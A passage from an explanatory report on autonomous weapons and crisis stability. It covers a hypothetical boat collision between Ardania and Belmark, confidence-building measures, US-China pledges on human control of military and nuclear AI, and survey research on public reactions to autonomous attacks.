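This opacity also hurts a state that wants to look dangerous. The CNAS paper predicted that rivals would disbelieve any state that claimed to have built a Dead Hand its leaders couldn't stop. The British respondents later found an automated Russian threat more believable, but they had read that the system was on.

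A promise of human control is even harder to prove. Ardania can cut a boat's radio link while Belmark's observers watch, to show that the boat can steer itself, but it can't demonstrate that the boat will never steer itself on patrol.

### What could Belmark learn after the collision?

Governments have long used confidence-building measures to reduce the risk of a war that neither side wants. These include sharing information, warning each other of military movements, admitting observers and agreeing on rules of conduct. Unlike arms control, they don't require anyone to give up a weapon. Belmark would learn something different about the ramming from each kind of measure.

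**Pledges.** If Ardania had published a policy that a person must approve any use of force, Belmark could argue that either an officer ordered the ramming or Ardania broke its own policy. The pledge wouldn't show which was true, but it would make blaming the software embarrassing for Ardania.

The effect of renouncing autonomous weapons depends on how they are defined. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if people cannot oversee it or shut it off once it is running. Under that definition, a boat with an off switch that nobody touches is not autonomous, and Ardania could renounce autonomous weapons without changing anything in its fleet.

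Ardania could mark its self-steering boats with a particular light or radio signal. CNAS compares this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The pilot is showing real missiles, but a light doesn't prove that a boat is steering itself. Ardania could mark a remotely steered boat as autonomous, ram someone with it and blame the software.

Markings are more useful before a collision, when both sides want to avoid one. A Belmark captain who knows that no one is steering the other boat won't rely on a shouted warning and will stay further away. But even an honest signal can mislead, because many systems switch modes during a mission, and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own autonomous systems.

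Ardania and Belmark could agree that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from crewed ones and never fire first. Belmark's radar could then record whether a boat had broken the distance rule, whether a human or an AI was steering. This is the strongest idea in the CNAS paper, because outsiders can watch what a boat does even though they can't inspect its code.

The radar track would not show whether anyone meant to hit the patrol boat. Belmark might care less about intent if the rules made the owner pay for the damage and withdraw the boats either way.

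The two countries could also ban uncrewed boats from the waters around the island. A ban would be easy to monitor but hard to negotiate, since states most need such bans in places they both claim. Ardania's government would have to explain to its voters why its uncrewed boats couldn't patrol an island it considers its own.

Ardania could tell Belmark in advance where its boats will patrol, and call within minutes of the collision. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for such emergencies in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

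Ardania could best convince Belmark on the phone by offering something Belmark can check. If Ardania says that all its boats in the area will turn back within 20 minutes, and they do, Belmark learns that somebody is in control now, but not who was in control when the boats collided. If the other boats have lost their radio links, Ardania can't recall them, and the call may leave Belmark more frightened.

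A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China, which described the balloon as a civilian craft blown off course, declined. A call should help in just this kind of case, when an uncrewed craft intrudes and its owner says it was an accident.

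**Technical inspection.** Belmark's experts could examine the boat and might establish that its gun can't fire without a coded signal from shore. That restriction is in the hardware, so it takes effort to change. Inspecting the software is less useful, because Ardania could replace it the next day. Ardania would also be as reluctant to share the code as to share a weapon's logs.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check human control without revealing so much. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including who had authorised it, and would give outsiders only a short code calculated from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If Belmark later demanded the record of one attack, it could use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

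Belmark could also ask for files at random. To use made-up numbers, if one attack in ten had no human approval and Belmark opened 20 files, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. But an officer who approved everything without looking would leave perfect records. The system also wouldn't help with the ramming unless it covered steering as well as shooting, because Ardania maintains that the boat never attacked anyone. No government is publicly known to have adopted a system like this.

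### An agreement for autonomous incidents

CNAS proposes combining several of these tools in an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years before that agreement, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days.

The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also had to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés and meet regularly to review how the rules were working. None of this required either side to know what the other's captains were thinking or what orders they had.

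In 1972, a government could not supervise every manoeuvre of a warship far from home, and its rival could not tell which manoeuvres the government had approved. The same is true of an autonomous boat. A Soviet captain, though, could be told "defend our claims, but don't start a war" and work out what that meant in a situation nobody had foreseen. For an autonomous boat, somebody would have to translate that instruction into distances and speeds.

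Analysts generally regard the 1972 agreement as a success, though nobody can count the collisions it prevented. Later agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on safe encounters in 2014, but dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft have continued.

India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit the use of force on their disputed border. Their soldiers still fought there in June 2020, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. But they fought mainly with clubs and stones rather than guns, and CNAS thinks the agreements probably kept the death toll down. Neither side could verify the other's intentions there either, but each could see whether the other was shooting.

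Rules of this kind tend to fail when breaking them is advantageous enough. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare limited how warships could treat merchant vessels. Submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and Germany eventually let them sink ships without warning. A rule that autonomous boats must stay 500 metres away might last through years of tense patrols but collapse on the first day of a war, when boats that break it would have an advantage.

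### What governments have promised

Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

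China resisted making a public declaration until 16 November 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that day and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

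The 2024 wording is narrower than the American policy because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If Xi ordered a launch because software falsely detected incoming American missiles, a human would have made the decision, and the statement would not have prevented the mistake.

Russia has made no such public commitment, although it inherited the Dead Hand. It has also been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. CNAS suggested that nuclear powers promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms. That promise would be easier to check than one about decisions, because a crewed aircraft or submarine looks different from an uncrewed one.

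For other weapons, the main document is an American-led Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that 60 countries have endorsed it. China and Russia are not among them.

Xi's summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but each government published its own account of what they had settled. They would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

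The military memorandum may matter more than the AI channel after a ramming at sea. Neither government's description of the channel defines an AI incident, and the two governments use different names for the subject. The American version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". An American officer whose drone has hit a Chinese ship would have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

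Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first would cover an autonomous boat's decision to ram a patrol boat.

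AsiaOne's report relies on Bessent's remarks and quotes no written agreement that could settle which version is right. It mentions other safeguards but doesn't name them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. During the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

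### Is any of this more than talk?

If Ardania would promise human control whether or not it meant to keep the promise, Belmark learns nothing from hearing it. Economists call this cheap talk, and the nuclear pledges look a lot like it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the 2024 statement did not come from any worry that either country was about to hand nuclear decisions to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). CNAS finds it reassuring that states would sign such a pledge only if it matched what they already planned to do, because a state that cheated would then do little harm to the others. By the same reasoning, a state that signs honestly also changes little by signing.

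A state may also prefer to leave its rival unsure. If Belmark's captains suspect that Ardania's boats might open fire without a human order, they will keep their distance, and Ardania gets a buffer zone without having to enforce it. Ardania may also want to harass patrol boats and blame the software afterwards. A nuclear state may want to keep a Dead Hand available for the same reasons the Soviets did, or at least let others think it has one.

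Rules can make an accident easier to explain, even though they don't prove who was in control. In a hypothetical case, Ardania's boats pass Belmark's 300 times a year. With no rules, they come within 100 metres on 60 of those passes, and a collision looks like more bullying. If Ardania has agreed to stay 500 metres away and has done so on the other 299 passes, the collision looks like an exception. Ardania also has an obvious way to respond, by reporting the breach, recalling the boats and paying for the damage. Belmark may still doubt the explanation, or may not calm down even if it believes it, but it has a record to check the explanation against.

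The same record makes it harder for Ardania to pass off deliberate acts as malfunctions. It can use that excuse once or twice, but a third claimed malfunction that pushed Belmark's boats away from the island would use up the trust its good behaviour had earned. Ardania therefore has a reason to keep the rules, which a promise of human control alone doesn't give it.

The argument depends on rivals meeting often enough to build up a record, as patrol boats and drones do. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Russia, China and the United States have had no series of ordinary encounters in which to show that a person makes the decision. A rival has to rely instead on spies, on hardware it can see, and on its own judgement that no leader would willingly give up that choice.

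## How well do these experiments speak for real adversaries?

Researchers have mostly surveyed Americans and Britons, usually about weapons their own side would use. Real adversaries are from other countries and would face those weapons. Studies in more countries can show whether nationality matters, but very few of them ask respondents to imagine being the target.

### Beyond the United States and Britain

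In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban, lists Russia and China among the 26. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 22% were in favour. Indians were the most favourable, with 50% for and 37% against. The Chinese were both more supportive than Americans (32% compared with 24%) and more opposed (60% compared with 52%), because fewer of them were undecided. The question didn't specify whose weapons they were, so the poll can't show how people feel about an enemy's.

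In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Their summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that the opponent's identity made no significant difference, which eases the worry that terrorist scenarios inflate approval. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

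But in this experiment, the weapon attacks the enemy. No participant had to imagine an autonomous weapon attacking their own country, so we can't conclude that Chinese people would react to an American weapon as Americans would to a Chinese one.

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses, though the gap was smaller in China and Taiwan. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89).

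Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Support depended most on whether people thought AI would benefit society, and then on how hawkish they were. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, but those who distrusted it completely scored only about 0.3 points higher than those who trusted it completely. The survey left out Russia, Ukraine, Israel and India, all of which have recently used drones in combat.

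Other experiments on foreign policy also suggest that results often carry over from one country to another. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated four well-known experiments in several countries, and the reluctance to attack a democracy was almost the same in Brazil (0.21 points) and Germany (0.24). China may be different. In a separate comparison, Brazilians were less willing to use force against a democracy, but Chinese respondents didn't seem to care whether the target was a democracy once the researchers accounted for UN approval.

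Two of the studies already described surveyed Russians. One found that they assigned about as little responsibility to an enemy's drones as to their own. The other, by RAND, found that robots didn't change their support for an intervention.

The evidence on Russian experts comes from what they publish. For *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) reviewed speeches, press reports and military journals. Vadim Kozyulin, an analyst at a Moscow think tank, wrote that combat robots had become a symbol of the armed forces' revival and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Officials and military writers also present robots as a way to guard Russia's very long border with fewer soldiers.

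People who think this way about their own robots may also see a rival's robots as a sign of strength or thrift rather than weak resolve. That is a guess. These texts were partly meant to impress, and Nadibaidze reviewed them before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Chinese officers and scholars also write about military AI, but nobody seems to have published a survey of how they would interpret an attack by an autonomous weapon.

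### What changes Americans' minds?

The most informative American experiment on autonomous weapons is in *Algorithmic Aversion*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Respondents said whether they would prefer the commander to attack a suspected training camp with a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one.

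When the scenario didn't mention the risk of hitting civilians by mistake, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that the two drones were equally likely to make that mistake, or that the remotely piloted drone was slightly or much more likely to. The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which imply roughly these shares:

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
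|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 65% |

A small advantage in accuracy persuaded about half of the respondents, and a larger advantage made no clear further difference. About a third still preferred a human pilot who was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake.

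The researchers also tested whether people object because nobody would be held accountable for a mistake. One group read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, which didn't significantly change their preference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to choose it. Concern about human dignity was only weakly related to people's choices.

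Beliefs about error therefore seem to matter most when Americans judge their own side's weapons. But accuracy may have the opposite effect when the weapon belongs to an enemy. If Belmarkers think Ardania's weapon rarely makes mistakes, they have more reason to conclude that the sinking of their patrol boat was deliberate.

### Do people object on principle?

Researchers have argued for years about whether people oppose autonomous weapons on principle or only in some circumstances. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55% opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, while 26% were in favour. Active-duty troops were the most opposed. Calling the weapons "lethal robots" instead of using dry military language made almost no difference, Carpenter wrote in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter*.

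Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers and reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that opponents mostly gave moral reasons, such as a machine's lack of conscience and the danger to foreign civilians. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cited such opposition because the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the British study of automated nuclear threats, challenged this argument in 2016. When he asked Americans a similar question without any context, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour. Opposition fell among people who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated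 the public conscience.

Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had asked leading questions. The scenarios mentioned possible advantages of the weapons but not dead civilians or malfunctions, and they encouraged people to think about what was useful rather than what was right. Carpenter argued that some people will accept torture if a survey tells them it would stop a bomb, but that this doesn't show they have no moral objection to it.

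In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that most people have no settled opinion about weapons they have hardly thought about. They form one by listening to politicians and campaigners, so an experiment that supplies arguments resembles a real debate more than a neutral question does. Horowitz also pointed out that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. In response, Carpenter accepted that such experiments were legitimate but still denied that this one measured conscience.

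Later evidence partly supports both. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey 2026) found that moral conviction was common in two large American surveys, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons protected civilians. In Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's experiment, about half of the respondents changed their choice when the machine became slightly more accurate, and a third would not choose it even when it was much more accurate. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis 2026), a trial registered in May, measures how much better than people a machine must be before respondents will accept it.

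The reasons people gave Carpenter suggest that they would object more to an enemy's autonomous weapons than to their own. The most common argument for these weapons, that they protect troops, gives Belmarkers no reason to accept Ardania's, while the objections about conscience and civilian deaths still apply. Horowitz's point about politicians applies as well, because Belmarkers will hear about the sinking from their own government. That government can call the weapon precise and the attack deliberate if it wants to retaliate, or call the weapon unreliable if it wants to avoid a war.

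### From a survey answer to a government's decision

Even a well-run experiment may not show how a country would behave after an attack, partly because respondents fill in what the scenario leaves out. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 Americans to estimate how likely an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one were to hit the wrong target. The average guesses were about 55% and 37%, although the scenario gave no reason to think the risks differed.

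Belmarkers who read that "an autonomous weapon" sank the boat may similarly assume that it malfunctioned, that Ardania's technology is ahead of theirs, or that Ardania plans many more attacks because it risks no crews. Any of these assumptions could change how much retaliation they want, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to the machine itself.

Researchers can keep respondents from making their own assumptions about the weapon by stating the facts, for example that it makes no more mistakes than a crew. But in a real crisis people would make assumptions that would affect how they reacted. An experiment that rules these out measures the effect of delegation alone, while one that leaves them open comes closer to predicting the reaction to a real attack. It is better to leave some facts open and then ask respondents what they assumed.

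A second problem is that people may be bad at predicting how angry they would be. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy for days. Participants who spend two minutes reading about twelve fictional sailors don't feel that kind of anger.

If two groups of respondents both understate their anger, the difference between them may or may not hold in a real crisis. Suppose that 60% want an air strike after an attack by a crew and 52% after an attack by a machine, a gap of 8 points. If a real attack made nearly everyone furious, the figures might be 93% and 91%, and the gap would hardly matter. People might also pay less attention to the machine in a real crisis. Every respondent reads a sentence about it in the survey, whereas Iran's state media hardly mentioned AI when they covered the school in Minab.

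Members of the public also don't decide whether to go to war. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 results from experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, officials and officers. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of them, or about 12%. This seems to justify using the public as a stand-in for leaders.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found the same broad pattern, but also found that it is weak evidence that elites and the public think alike. They set aside 23 results that were not real tests of political behaviour. Of the other 139, only 28 showed a significant effect on the public. If a scenario affects neither group, the two will look alike even if they think very differently. In 12 (43%) of the 28 results where the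 public was affected, elites reacted significantly differently.

That figure may be too high, because some of the 28 effects were probably flukes that would not recur among elites. Still, 28 cases are too few to show that leaders react like the public. Guntermann and Lenz did confirm that the two groups' opinions are closely related when neither group receives an experimental treatment.

*Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports substantial gaps between British citizens and members of parliament. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) attributes such gaps to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and paying them little attention. The public also knows little about autonomous weapons and pays them little attention, so gaps are likely there too. There is already one example, in which British MPs, unlike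 the public, did not find a nuclear threat more believable when it was automated.

Public opinion can still influence leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) reports that British parliamentarians, and British and American government employees, were also more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a non-nuclear country if the public was in favour.

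But leaders respond to what they think the public wants, and they can be wrong about that. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) found in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* that elites underestimate how much the public responds to international organisations. If Belmark's ministers wrongly assume that voters are furious about the patrol boat, a survey of voters will not predict what the ministers do.

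### The missing experiment

A better experiment would survey people in two rival countries about an attack by the other country. India and Pakistan would be a good pair because their drone exchange in 2025 makes the scenario easy to imagine, and because Indians and Americans have already answered questions about lost drones differently. Surveying a hostile public is possible. The Peace Research Center Prague describes an experiment about using nuclear weapons against NATO, conducted on a representative sample of Russians after the invasion of Ukraine.

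In the Belmark version, every respondent would read that an Ardanian attack had sunk a patrol boat in Belmark's waters and killed 12 sailors. The researchers would randomly vary who carried out the attack and what Ardania said about it, for a total of nine combinations.

| Attacker | Deliberate | Accidental | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | Ardania says it ordered the crew to sink the boat | Ardania says the crew mistook the boat for a landing craft | Ardania says nothing |
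| Remotely piloted drone | Ardania says it ordered the pilot to sink the boat | Ardania says the pilot mistook the boat for a landing craft | Ardania says nothing |
| Autonomous weapon | Ardania says it set the weapon to attack Belmark's patrol boats | Ardania says the weapon mistook the boat for a landing craft | Ardania says nothing |

An experiment needs a remotely piloted drone, as well as a crewed aircraft and an autonomous weapon, to separate two effects. Comparing the drone with the crewed aircraft shows what changes when no attacker is in danger, and comparing it with the autonomous weapon shows what changes when no person picks the particular boat.

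Respondents would first choose Belmark's response from a list ranging from a protest to air strikes, so that later questions could not influence the choice. They would then say how much they blame the weapon, the pilot or crew, the commander, Ardania's leaders and Ardania as a whole. To measure perceived resolve, they would rate how likely Ardania is to keep fighting if Belmark hits back. They would also report how angry and afraid they feel, whether they think the attack was an accident and whether they expect another. A final question would check whether they remember who or what attacked. Only 13 of the 139 results that Guntermann and Lenz examined included such a check.

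The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose about half of respondents want an air strike and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. By convention they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then about

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

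The two 0.5s are the shares who do and don't want the strike, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. Rounding up to 1,600 people per group gives 14,400 in each country and 28,800 in all. With 500 people per group, the experiment would find a real 5-point difference about 35% of the time. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has 11% power, so a small experiment that found no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

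Even 1,600 people per group may be too few for some questions. Researchers might want to know whether claiming an accident calms people more when a machine made the mistake than when a crew did. Testing this means comparing two differences, which takes about 3,100 people per group. But combining the three explanations would let them detect an overall difference of about 3 points between crews and autonomous weapons. A cheaper first version could compare only the remotely piloted drone and the autonomous weapon, with no explanation from Ardania, and would need about 3,200 people in each country.

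No country has enough ministers and generals to repeat the experiment with 14,400 of them. With 100 officers in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. Researchers could collect more data from a small group by showing each officer several versions, as in the study of British MPs. They could also ask the officers to guess how the public had answered.

Some results would be easy to interpret. If Belmarkers were calmer about the autonomous weapon only when Ardania said nothing, they would probably be assuming a malfunction, and Ardania would lose that advantage once it admitted to a deliberate attack. If they were calmer even when Ardania said it had meant to sink the boat, then handing the choice to a machine would have reduced their desire to retaliate. If they were angrier about the machine's mistake than the crew's, their reaction would match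 that of the security experts who were more likely to retaliate when an AI error killed their troops.
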